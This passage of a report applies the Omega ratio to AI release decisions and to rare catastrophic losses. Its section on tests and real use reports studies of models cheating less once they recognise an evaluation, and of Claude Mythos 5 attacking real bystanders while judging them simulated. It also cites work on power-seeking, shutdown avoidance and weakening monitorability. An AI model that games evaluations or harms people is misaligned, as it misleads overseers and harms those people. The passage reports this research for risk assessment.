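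Omega changes only if gains and losses shrink by different factors. Suppose the pilot's few customers were just as likely to cause the full $100 billion catastrophe as the general public. The pilot would have almost all of Broad's expected loss but only a thousandth of its profit, so its Omega would rightly fall to about 0.01.

### Why investors wanted this property

In *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*, Cherny and Madan (2009) made scale invariance one of their axioms for scoring investments. *Dynamic quasi-concave performance measures* (2012) explains that such a score judges a "direction of trade" rather than a particular position. Buying 100 shares in a company and buying 10,000 are trades in the same direction, so they get the same score. The score helps an investor decide which shares to buy, and the investor then decides how many based on wealth and appetite for risk.

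This division of labour works when investors can buy any amount at the same price. They can also dilute a risky portfolio with Treasury bills, which shrinks every gain and loss relative to the riskless return without changing the mix of shares. A fund manager shouldn't get a better score just for holding more Treasury bills.

According to Pitera and Rásonyi's *Utility-Based Acceptability Indices* (2023), Cherny and Madan point out in their concluding section that scale invariance rules out using their index to measure preferences. Many people would accept a coin flip that wins $20 or loses $10 but refuse one that wins $200,000 or loses $100,000, even though both bets have an Omega of 2.

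Size can matter even for ordinary investments. Righi (2021), in *Star-shaped acceptability indexes*, gives the example of liquidity risk, the potential loss from having trouble trading a large position. Rosazza Gianin and Sgarra argued in 2013 that scale invariance fails to capture all the risks of an illiquid market, and *Dynamic Conic Finance via Backward Stochastic Difference Equations* (2014) follows them in adopting a weaker condition. Righi's rule is that shrinking an acceptable position must never make it unacceptable at the same level. This allows a score to penalise size but doesn't require it to, and Omega at a threshold of 0 meets the rule without ever penalising size.

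Pitera and Rásonyi propose an index that does depend on the size of a position. It is the highest level of risk aversion at which the position is still worth taking, so halving a position doubles its score. In one version, a person with risk aversion γ values an outcome x at −e^(−γx), and the index is the γ at which that person is indifferent between deploying and not deploying. With outcomes in millions of dollars, the index is about 0.000036 for Broad, 0.000091 for Hardened and 0.30 for Restricted. The pilot of Broad scores 0.036, a thousand times the score of the full release.

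This index has the opposite bias, because a developer can raise the score without limit by shrinking the release. If Broad were released at a ten-thousandth of its full size, it would score 0.36, higher than the full-size Restricted, but would earn less than $9,000 a year on average.

Under Fishburn's model, which subtracts a penalty for losses from the mean, the best size can fall in between. For example, the penalty could be 0.001 times the average squared loss, again in millions of dollars. Scaling Broad by c multiplies its mean by c and its penalty by c², so the result is about 87.8c − 1,000c². This is largest when c is about 0.044, so someone with these preferences would release Broad at about 4.4% of its full size. The Sortino ratio uses the same squared losses but doesn't identify a best size, because it divides the mean by the square root of their average, which cancels c.

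How widely to release an AI system may be the most important safety decision. Restricted is safer than Broad partly because fewer people can use it, so a comparison that ignores size leaves out one of the main reasons to prefer Restricted. Decisions about size can also be hard to reverse. An investor can usually sell half a holding, but a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. And investors choose how much of their own money to risk, whereas most of a $100 billion loss would probably fall on people who had no say in the release.

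### Fixed thresholds and small releases

Scale invariance fails if the threshold is a fixed amount other than 0. At a threshold of $20 million, Broad has an Omega of 7.4, while the pilot has an Omega of 0 because even its best year earns only $100,000. A company using this threshold would reject the pilot merely for being small.

The effect reverses at thresholds below 0. At a threshold of −1,000, Broad's Omega is 111, but the pilot's is infinite because it can't lose more than $100 million. A negative threshold can therefore reward caution about size, but a developer could get round it by dividing Broad into a thousand pilots and scoring each one separately. Each pilot would have an infinite Omega, even though their combined losses would equal Broad's if they all shared the flaw behind the catastrophe and failed together.

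Keating and Shadwick state the general rule that rescaling the outcomes and the threshold together does not change Omega. The pilot therefore has an Omega of 4.4 at a threshold of 0.05, the same as the full release at a threshold of 50. Investors usually rescale automatically because they measure returns in percentages. A minimum return of 5% means $5 on an investment of $100 and $5 million on an investment of $100 million. A deployment has no equally obvious base for a percentage when most of the possible harm falls outside the company.

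*Coherent portfolio performance ratios* (2021) treats sensitivity to a fixed threshold as a defect because, unless the threshold equals the riskless return, fund managers can change their score just by changing their share of riskless assets. The paper proposes a threshold that moves with the portfolio's expected return. If not deploying is the riskless choice, one could set each deployment's threshold at half its mean. The thresholds would be 43.9 for Broad and 0.0439 for the pilot, and both would have an Omega of about 5.0. A moving threshold prevents fund managers from manipulating their score in this way, but for AI deployments it makes the ratio miss differences in scale again.

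### Running Broad for a hundred years

Repeating a deployment is different from making it larger. Suppose Broad runs for 100 years, each year's outcome is independent of the others, and the deployment continues after any catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, compared with 0.01% for a single year. The Omega ratio rises slightly, from 9.6 for a single year to about 10.7 for the 100-year total.

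In millions of dollars, the mean over a century is 100 × 87.8, or about 8,780. Ordinary bad years almost never cause a loss over the whole century, since more than 90 of the 100 years would have to be bad. The expected loss from catastrophes is 100 × 0.0001 × 100,000, or 1,000. But in a century with one catastrophe, the other 99 years earn about 9,700, which offsets nearly a tenth of the loss from the catastrophe. The expected shortfall is therefore about 904, and Omega is 1 + 8,780/904, or 10.7.

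Over longer periods the gap widens:

| Years of Broad | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Omega of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 126 |

In a thousand years with one catastrophe, the other years earn almost $98 billion, so the total is only slightly negative. Omega therefore rises steeply even as the risk of catastrophe grows to nearly one in ten. The probability ratio also rises, from 49 for one year to about 99 for a century, because it counts whole centuries that end in profit.

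Adding up each year's gains and losses assumes that later profits make up for earlier harm. That may be reasonable for a company's accounts, provided the company survives, but it is much less reasonable if the $100 billion stands for ten thousand deaths, which later profits can't reverse.

A product is unlikely to run for a thousand years, but the same arithmetic applies to anything repeated many times. If an AI agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on each task, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 tasks would be 63%. A popular agent could perform that many tasks in an afternoon.

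Independence is a strong assumption, because copies of one model share its flaws. Suppose 100 companies each run a deployment like Broad for one year. If their outcomes are independent, the total has an Omega of 10.7 and about a 1% chance of at least one $100 billion catastrophe. If they all succeed or fail together, the total is Broad multiplied by 100, with an Omega of 9.6 and a 0.01% chance of losing $10 trillion. The two Omegas are close, although governments would probably prepare very differently for the two risks.

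The length of the period affects a performance ratio. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) shows that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by the square root of 12 doesn't, in general, give the annual one. Omega has no simple conversion either, as the table shows. Anyone comparing two deployments by Omega should at least use the same period for both.

### When a catastrophe ends the series

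A catastrophe might also end the deployment, because regulators ban it or the developer goes bankrupt. Broad could then have at most one catastrophe, but no later profits could offset the loss. Over a planned 100 years, the Omega of the total would be about 10.2 instead of 10.7. The difference is small because a catastrophe is unlikely within the century, and because even 99 years of lost profits would come to less than $10 billion, compared with the $100 billion loss from the catastrophe.

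The result is stranger if nobody sets an end date and the deployment runs until its catastrophe happens. The catastrophe is then certain. On average it arrives after 10,000 years, by which time Broad has earned roughly $978 billion. The total is negative only if the catastrophe comes in about the first thousand years, so Omega is about 180. This option is certain to end in a $100 billion catastrophe, yet it scores nearly 19 times as high as a single year of Broad, which will almost certainly avoid one. (Discounting future profits would lower the score considerably.)

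Bankruptcy also shifts losses to others. If Broad's developer is worth $1 billion, it can lose no more than that, and others bear the remaining $99 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe. Counting only the developer's own gains and losses, the expected shortfall is 0.199 + 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 0.3, and Omega is about 328. Hardened, whose catastrophe is a hundred times less likely, scores 327 when everyone's losses count. A developer that looked only at its own accounts could therefore rate Broad as highly as Hardened.

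### How the size of a release changes expected harm

Anterola and colleagues approach size more directly, by estimating how much harm each manner of release would add. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N) by the probability of success (P) and the damage per success (h). They add up the increase that AI causes across all types of attack, then multiply by an exposure factor s for the manner of release:

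expected harm = s × sum of (N × P × h)

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divide this among ten types of attack. Ransomware against large companies, for instance, accounts for $100 billion, from 50,000 attempts, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, or 5,000 a year. They estimate that 60% of these would succeed, because the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten trials. The extra harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

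Across all ten types, public API access adds $67.9 billion a year. The exposure factors then give the figures for other kinds of release. The last column gives the range of results if cybercrime now costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

| Manner of release | Exposure factor | Extra expected harm a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
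| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Trusted access means access for vetted customers. Its factor varies because identity checks stop most unskilled criminals, but a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate business.

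To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to 1/67.9 of its level under public access, or about 1.5%. A limit of $500 million would require about 0.74%. Under the central assumptions, trusted access cuts exposure to about 0.5%.

Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and describe the exposure factors as "uncited author priors". They treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, and don't claim that any existing trusted-access system achieves it. If trusted access let through 5% of the added ransomware and data theft against large companies, instead of the assumed 0.9%, that alone would push the total above $1 billion.

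The model also leaves out how AI helps defenders. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and other common attacks, where defences may improve most. If defenders offset all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, and the required exposure would rise to around 5.5%. The conclusion that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion is therefore much firmer than the exact percentage. Most of the estimated harm comes from many small crimes, so a yearly total above $1 billion doesn't imply a single catastrophe of that size.

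The model covers only harm, so calculating an Omega requires an assumption about benefits. Suppose public access brought an expected gain of $679 billion a year and the $67.9 billion of harm were the whole expected shortfall. Omega would be 10. If the developer cut exposure to 1.5% and the benefits shrank by the same factor, the expected gain would be about $10 billion and the expected harm about $1 billion, so Omega would still be 10. Open weights would also score 10 if they doubled both the benefits and the harm of public access. A release that met the target would therefore tie with one whose expected harm was 136 times the target.

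Omega rises when safeguards stop attackers more effectively than they stop customers. If trusted access kept a fifth of the benefits, its expected gain would be about $136 billion and its expected harm $0.32 billion, giving an Omega above 400. But a safer release scores worse whenever its benefits shrink proportionally more than its harm. If internal use brought a gain of $50 million and caused $10 million of harm, its Omega would be 5, half that of public access, even though public access causes almost 7,000 times as much harm.

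## Estimating losses that testing has not shown

Each Omega so far has come from a table of assumed probabilities. For a real deployment, those probabilities are unknown, so an analyst has to estimate Omega from observed outcomes, which may not include the catastrophe.

The calculation itself is easy. For observed outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, it is

estimated Ω(τ) = sum of max(x_t − τ, 0) / sum of max(τ − x_t, 0)

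di Tollo, Kaucic and Piccotto (2026), in *A Two-Stage Decision Support System for Sustainability-Aware Long-Short Portfolio Optimization*, use this formula to choose European shares, with the return on a market benchmark in each period as the threshold.

Keating and Shadwick claim that Omega is "not plagued by sampling uncertainty" because it is calculated directly from the observed distribution and requires no estimates. This is true of the data already collected. Fitting a bell curve to past returns can misdescribe them, and Omega avoids that error. But people use Omega to choose between future prospects, and the observed returns are only a sample of what could happen, so sampling uncertainty remains.

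### Ten thousand draws from Broad

Suppose an analyst simulates 10,000 independent years of Broad and calculates Omega from the results, with the threshold at 0. The true value is 9.6, but the estimate depends almost entirely on how many catastrophes occur in the simulation.

| Catastrophes in 10,000 draws | Probability | Estimated Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | about 490 |
| 1 | 37% | about 9.6 |
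| 2 | 18% | about 4.9 |
| 3 or more | 8% | about 3.2 or less |

If each trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 independent trials is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. The sample then contains only ordinary losses, and the estimated Omega is about fifty times too high. Averaged over many samples of 10,000 trials, with or without a catastrophe, the estimate is about 186. The estimated shortfall is right on average, but Omega divides by it, so samples with a small shortfall raise the average Omega disproportionately.

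Restricted's Omega is much easier to estimate, because 10,000 draws contain about 500 bad years. About 95% of samples give an estimate between 70 and 84, close to the true value of 76. So in more than a third of samples, Broad's estimated Omega is over six times Restricted's, although its true Omega is only an eighth as high.

In 99% of samples, Hardened's catastrophe does not appear, and its estimated Omega is also about 490. If an analyst takes 10,000 draws from each deployment, there is a 36% chance that neither sample contains a catastrophe, in which case the data would not show that Hardened's safeguards have any effect.

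Error bars don't necessarily reveal the problem. A common method for computing them is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data and measures how much the estimate varies. If the data contain no catastrophe, none of the new samples will either. For Broad, the bootstrap would give a range of roughly 430 to 570, which looks reassuringly narrow but is far above 9.6.

A 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe at least once takes about 30,000 draws from Broad or about 3 million from Hardened. An analyst who has seen one catastrophe still knows little about how likely it is. To estimate the probability to within about 20%, the analyst would need to see around a hundred catastrophes, which means a million draws from Broad or 100 million from Hardened.

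Each draw is a year of deployment, so nobody will ever collect such a sample from experience. Simulation doesn't solve this, because the programmer decides how often a simulated catastrophe occurs.

Keating and Shadwick give an example of a mixture with an unexpectedly heavy tail. They attribute the effect to the eighth, tenth and higher moments (averages of returns raised to those powers), which they say nobody can estimate from real data. They regard this as an argument for Omega, which doesn't need any moments. But they calculated their two Omega curves from exact formulas for the distributions. An analyst with real data would first need to observe losses in the tail. A loss of four standard deviations occurs about once in 11,000 returns from the mixture, so the first one would take, on average, more than 40 years of daily trading to appear.

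### What a clean record can rule out

If a sample contains no losses, the formula divides by zero. In that case, di Tollo and colleagues set Omega to infinity. This is a practical rule for a program that has to compare portfolios, but it rewards short tests, because a developer who stops testing early is more likely to get an infinite score. Broad has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a loss, a 55% chance of getting through thirty and a 13% chance of getting through a hundred.

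A clean record is better used to set an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

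If p were above the limit, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This does not imply a 95% chance that p is below the limit.

For Broad, a catastrophe probability of 3 in 10,000 would add $30 million a year to the expected shortfall and reduce Omega to 3.2. Ten thousand draws without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with any Omega from about 3.2 to 490. This range assumes that a catastrophe is known to cost $100 billion. The rule of three limits the probability of a catastrophe but not its size, so if the possible loss has no known maximum, Omega could be arbitrarily close to zero despite a clean record.

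The rule also gives the amount of testing a claim requires. Hardened ranks above Restricted only if the probability of its catastrophe is below about 1 in 92,000 a year. To show this from test results alone, a developer would need about 275,000 years of testing without a catastrophe.

Test requests are far easier to collect than years of data. But a model that passes 10,000 test requests without a failure could still fail on 3 in 10,000, which would be 300 failures a day if it handled a million similar requests a day.

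### Rare answers from language models

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse the same request a thousand times and then answer it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries, such as a request for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the queries used a jailbreak.

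They first collected one answer per query, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. They then collected 10,000 answers per query, with the model choosing words at random in the usual way. Another model classified each answer as harmful or harmless.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
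| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The extra sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B did. After about 1,000 samples per query, the order reversed.

The last column shows the share of queries that the model answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts. A query with one harmful answer counts as much as a query with 5,000, so the 74% measures how widespread the weakness is, not how often users would encounter it.

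The judge's errors also matter more as the number of samples per query grows. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of safe queries would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. The judge was probably not that unreliable on all the models, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of queries with Olmo-3-7B. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and these mistakes could most affect the figures for the rarest answers.

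Collecting 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so they used importance sampling, an established way of estimating the probability of rare events. It samples from an altered process in which the event is more common, then corrects for the alteration. If a simulation of Broad produced a catastrophe in half of all years instead of one in ten thousand, each catastrophe would count as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of an occurrence. Simulating a hundred altered years would then estimate the probability about as precisely as simulating a million ordinary ones.

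The correction is circular for Broad because it uses the probability the analyst wants to find. It isn't circular for a language model, because software can calculate how likely the original model and an altered version each are to produce a particular answer. Nobody knows in advance which answers are harmful or what their total probability is.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The reduction was greatest for the rarest behaviour. Their method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems. They tested it on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering, not on agents carrying out long tasks.

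The brute-force figures used to check the estimate are imprecise when the probability is low. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. For much smaller probabilities, there is nothing to check the estimate against.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, and a 19% chance for the worst of the 25 rewordings. So even a very precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk when thousands of users ask for the same thing in their own words.

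### From a small test to a large deployment

A deployed model may receive more requests in a day than its developer could test in years. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the worst of those requests from a small test. They estimate each test query's probability of producing a harmful output, even if no harmful output has appeared. They then measure how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.

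Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. For a wide class of distributions, these extremes follow one of a few standard patterns, whatever the middle of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each one is.

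Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

The main tests used generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and calculated how likely each query was to produce a particular harmful text. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

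The new method's average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

These forecasts are more accurate than the alternative, but ranking deployments by Omega would require better ones. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 and the average error was a factor of 50, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A 50-fold error in either direction in Broad's probability of catastrophe could put its Omega anywhere from 0.2 to about 245.

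The method forecast misaligned actions more accurately. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average logarithmic error was 0.06, but it rose to 0.19 for the cases a developer would most want to forecast, where no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad answer. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

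The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would require running that many. They expect the pattern to hold for larger deployments, but that is an extrapolation.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. They used 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the rewordings at random. On average, the first group would have included seven or eight versions of each original query, so the "unseen" queries were mostly new phrasings of queries already in that group.

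Extreme value theory also requires the disaster to follow the same pattern as the milder losses. Broad's disaster doesn't, since every ordinary loss is exactly $10 million and no curve fitted to those losses would suggest a loss of $100 billion. Data on ordinary bad years would be equally uninformative about a real catastrophe caused by a mechanism that never operates in those years.

Both methods give only the probability of a harmful output. Calculating an expected shortfall also requires estimates of how often such an output leads to real damage and how large that damage is.

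### When tests differ from use

All these calculations treat a test as a small sample of real use, which it often isn't, because attackers adapt to a model's defences and customers find new applications for it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can provide certainty about how it behaves elsewhere, or about how AI systems interact with users and with each other.

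More trials under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal or correct this kind of error. Three million clean trials could support the claim that Hardened has about a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. But if catastrophe were eleven times as likely in real use as in the trials, Hardened would rank below Restricted.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the pattern holds more widely,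 a test that the newer model recognised could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests, although one might expect from the above that models would look safer in tests than they are.

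Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark. A model that knows what a test is for can give the desired response, while one that guesses wrongly may do badly for reasons that wouldn't arise in real use.

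Suspecting a test can also make a model more dangerous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task, a cybersecurity test at Britain's AI Security Institute. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

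So the error can go in either direction, and testers can't correct for it by simply adding a safety margin in one direction. Anthropic reports how often awareness of a test shaped Claude Mythos 5.2's choices, but cheema objects that it gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can use the reported frequency to correct a failure rate.

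Developers can supplement tests by monitoring models in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployments and adversarial audits. Monitoring models in use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it may not stay reliable. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests of new models indicate that several of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening. Monitoring also can't directly measure how often catastrophes occur until some have occurred, so developers have to rely on warning signs for the worst harms.

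### Asking experts about harms nobody can stage

Some harms can't be tested. An evaluator can check whether a model gives useful advice about a biological weapon, but can't release one to count the deaths. The probabilities for such harms have to come from judgement.

Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation, in which analysts question experts about each step of a scenario, as Murray and colleagues do. The analysts should also report how uncertain the answers are and check the experts' calibration, that is, whether events an expert calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is easier to check for ordinary events than for one-in-a-million catastrophes, where no expert has a track record.

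Touzet and colleagues point out that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook how the steps depend on each other. Suppose Broad's catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a probability of 10%. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one in 10,000. If the fourth always follows from the third, it is one in 1,000. Broad's Omega would then be slightly below 1 instead of 9.6, even though the experts' estimate for each step would still be 10%.

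How an analyst combines different opinions matters just as much. Suppose three experts put the probability of Broad's catastrophe at one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in a million.

| Method of combining the three opinions | Broad's Omega |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 2.7 |
| Take the middle probability | 9.6 |
| Take the geometric mean of the probabilities | 20 |
| Calculate each expert's Omega and average the three | 112 |

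If each expert is equally likely to be right, the right method is to average their probabilities, because the expected shortfall is proportional to the probability. Averaging the Omegas gives the most optimistic expert too much influence. That expert's probability gives an Omega of 327, while the most worried expert can't lower the average much because Omega can't go below zero.

Experts can only assess harms that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the central difficulty with advanced AI. In medicine, researchers may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that many of the catastrophes AI could cause are ones nobody has imagined, so experts cannot assign them probabilities.

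They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would work independently and repeat the process. The idea comes partly from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack whose details include the street corner and the wind direction. A detailed story might also calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters can see how many unlikely things would have to happen.

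Leaving a scenario out of the Omega calculation gives it a probability of zero. Every omitted loss makes the expected shortfall too small and the score too high. Analysts may also overlook benefits, but an overlooked benefit has to be enormous to offset an overlooked catastrophe. Overlooking Broad's catastrophe multiplies its Omega by about 50, whereas counting an unnoticed source of profit that doubled its expected gain would only double its Omega. Writing more scenarios reduces these omissions, though Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't eliminate them.

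### Worst-case Omega

Instead of settling on one set of probabilities, an analyst can score each option by the worst set that seems plausible. Michalis Kapsos and two co-authors applied this idea to Omega in 2014. If U is the collection of plausible distributions, then

worst-case Ω(τ) = the lowest Ω(τ) for any distribution in U

The approach comes from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that still work well when the inputs are wrong. Georgantas (2018), in *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection*, explains that analysts usually define the set of plausible inputs carefully, so that the worst case isn't absurdly pessimistic. Georgantas compared ordinary and robust models, including one for Omega, on American data from 2005 to 2016, which include the financial crisis. The robust models did better on most measures. Analysts can use market data to estimate roughly how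 far returns can stray, but they have no comparable record for an AI catastrophe.

One could define the set by the rule of three. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean draws from each of the three deployment options. For each option, the rule then allows a probability of up to 3 in 10,000 for a catastrophe, which the developer assumes would lose $100 billion. The worst-case Omega is 3.2 for both Broad and Hardened, but only 1.2 for Restricted. Restricted comes last because the test data put the same limit on the probability of catastrophe for every option, so the options differ only in their ordinary profits. The data don't include the reasons for thinking Restricted safer, such as the vetting of its customers.

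Experts could use those reasons to give each option its own range:

| Option | Plausible annual probability of catastrophe | Highest Omega | Worst-case Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 82 | 1.0 |
| Restricted | 0 to 1 in a million | 76 | 63 |
| Hardened | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | 467 | 82 |

Ranked by the worst case, Hardened still comes first, Restricted second and Broad third. This is more informative than a single score because it shows that Hardened stays first even if its catastrophe is ten times as likely as in the original table. It also shows how little anyone knows about Broad.

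But the worst case always lies at the edge of the range, which the experts choose. If they raised the upper limit for Hardened from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, its worst-case Omega would fall to about 45 and Restricted would rank first. No feasible test could distinguish those two probabilities, and experts who have never seen the catastrophe happen probably can't either.

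## What ranking and optimising by Omega has produced

Most practical experience with Omega comes from investment funds. More recently, researchers have used it to score forecasting models, and a closely related measure to score AI trading agents. None of these studies ranks ways of releasing an AI system, but they give some idea of how often Omega changes a ranking and what happens when people build an option to score well on it.

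### Hedge funds

Keating and Shadwick ranked 16 hedge-fund indices, a world share index and a world government bond index by Omega with a threshold of 0, and again by the Sharpe ratio with a riskless return of 0. They used 100 monthly returns from 1993 to 2001. Only five of the 18 indices held the same place in both rankings. Keating and Shadwick saw this as clear evidence that features of the distribution beyond the mean and standard deviation matter.

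Keating and Shadwick's own correlations suggest a smaller effect. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. The measures ordered only 8 of the 153 pairs of indices differently, and no index moved more than three places. When Keating and Shadwick measured returns relative to the world share index, the correlation rose to 0.99.

Changing the threshold affected the ranking much more than changing the measure did. Keating and Shadwick ranked five of the indices at two other thresholds. The index that came first at −1% a month came last at +2%.

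Eling and Schuhmacher (2007) also found very little difference between rankings by various performance measures, according to Caporin and colleagues, who got similar results from their own tests on market data.

Caporin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 pairs of portfolios with five-year records. Some of the simulated managers had enough skill to add 1% a year, and others had none. The researchers took the pairs in which the portfolio with the higher mean also had the higher Sharpe ratio, and counted how often the other portfolio had the higher Omega. This happened in fewer than 1% of those pairs when Omega's threshold equalled the riskless return used in the Sharpe ratio, but in up to 39% when the threshold was 0 and the riskless return was 10%.

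Caporin and colleagues partly blame Omega for giving too much weight to average returns. The mismatch between 0 and 10% seems a better explanation. The simulated returns were close to bell curves, and for bell curves Omega depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above the threshold. The Sharpe ratio equals that number when the riskless return equals the threshold, so the two measures then rank returns identically.

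We can infer little from this agreement about AI deployments, whose outcomes are distributed nothing like a bell curve. In Keating and Shadwick's data, the worst month for any hedge-fund index was a loss of 15%, about ten times that index's average monthly gain. The loss from Broad's catastrophe is more than a thousand times its average annual gain. The two measures also rank different options first among the three deployments.

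### Forecasting models

Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, applied Omega to predictive models. A model's "return" each quarter is the squared error of a benchmark forecast minus the squared error of the model's forecast. The benchmark predicts a quantity from its last four values. Omega is the sum of the model's positive returns divided by the total size of its negative returns.

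Goulet Coulombe compared the models' forecasts of the American economy with the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table covers forecasts one quarter ahead. The average improvement is the percentage reduction in mean squared error over the period 2007 to 2019.

| Forecaster | Average improvement, 2007–2019 | Omega, 2007–2019 | Omega after the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
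| **GDP growth** | | | |
| Kernel ridge regression | 29% | 4.03 | 0.57 |
| Neural network | 21% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| TabPFN | 20% | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| Professional forecasters | 19% | 3.78 | 0.38 |
| Ridge regression | 17% | 2.61 | 1.57 |
| **Inflation** | | | |
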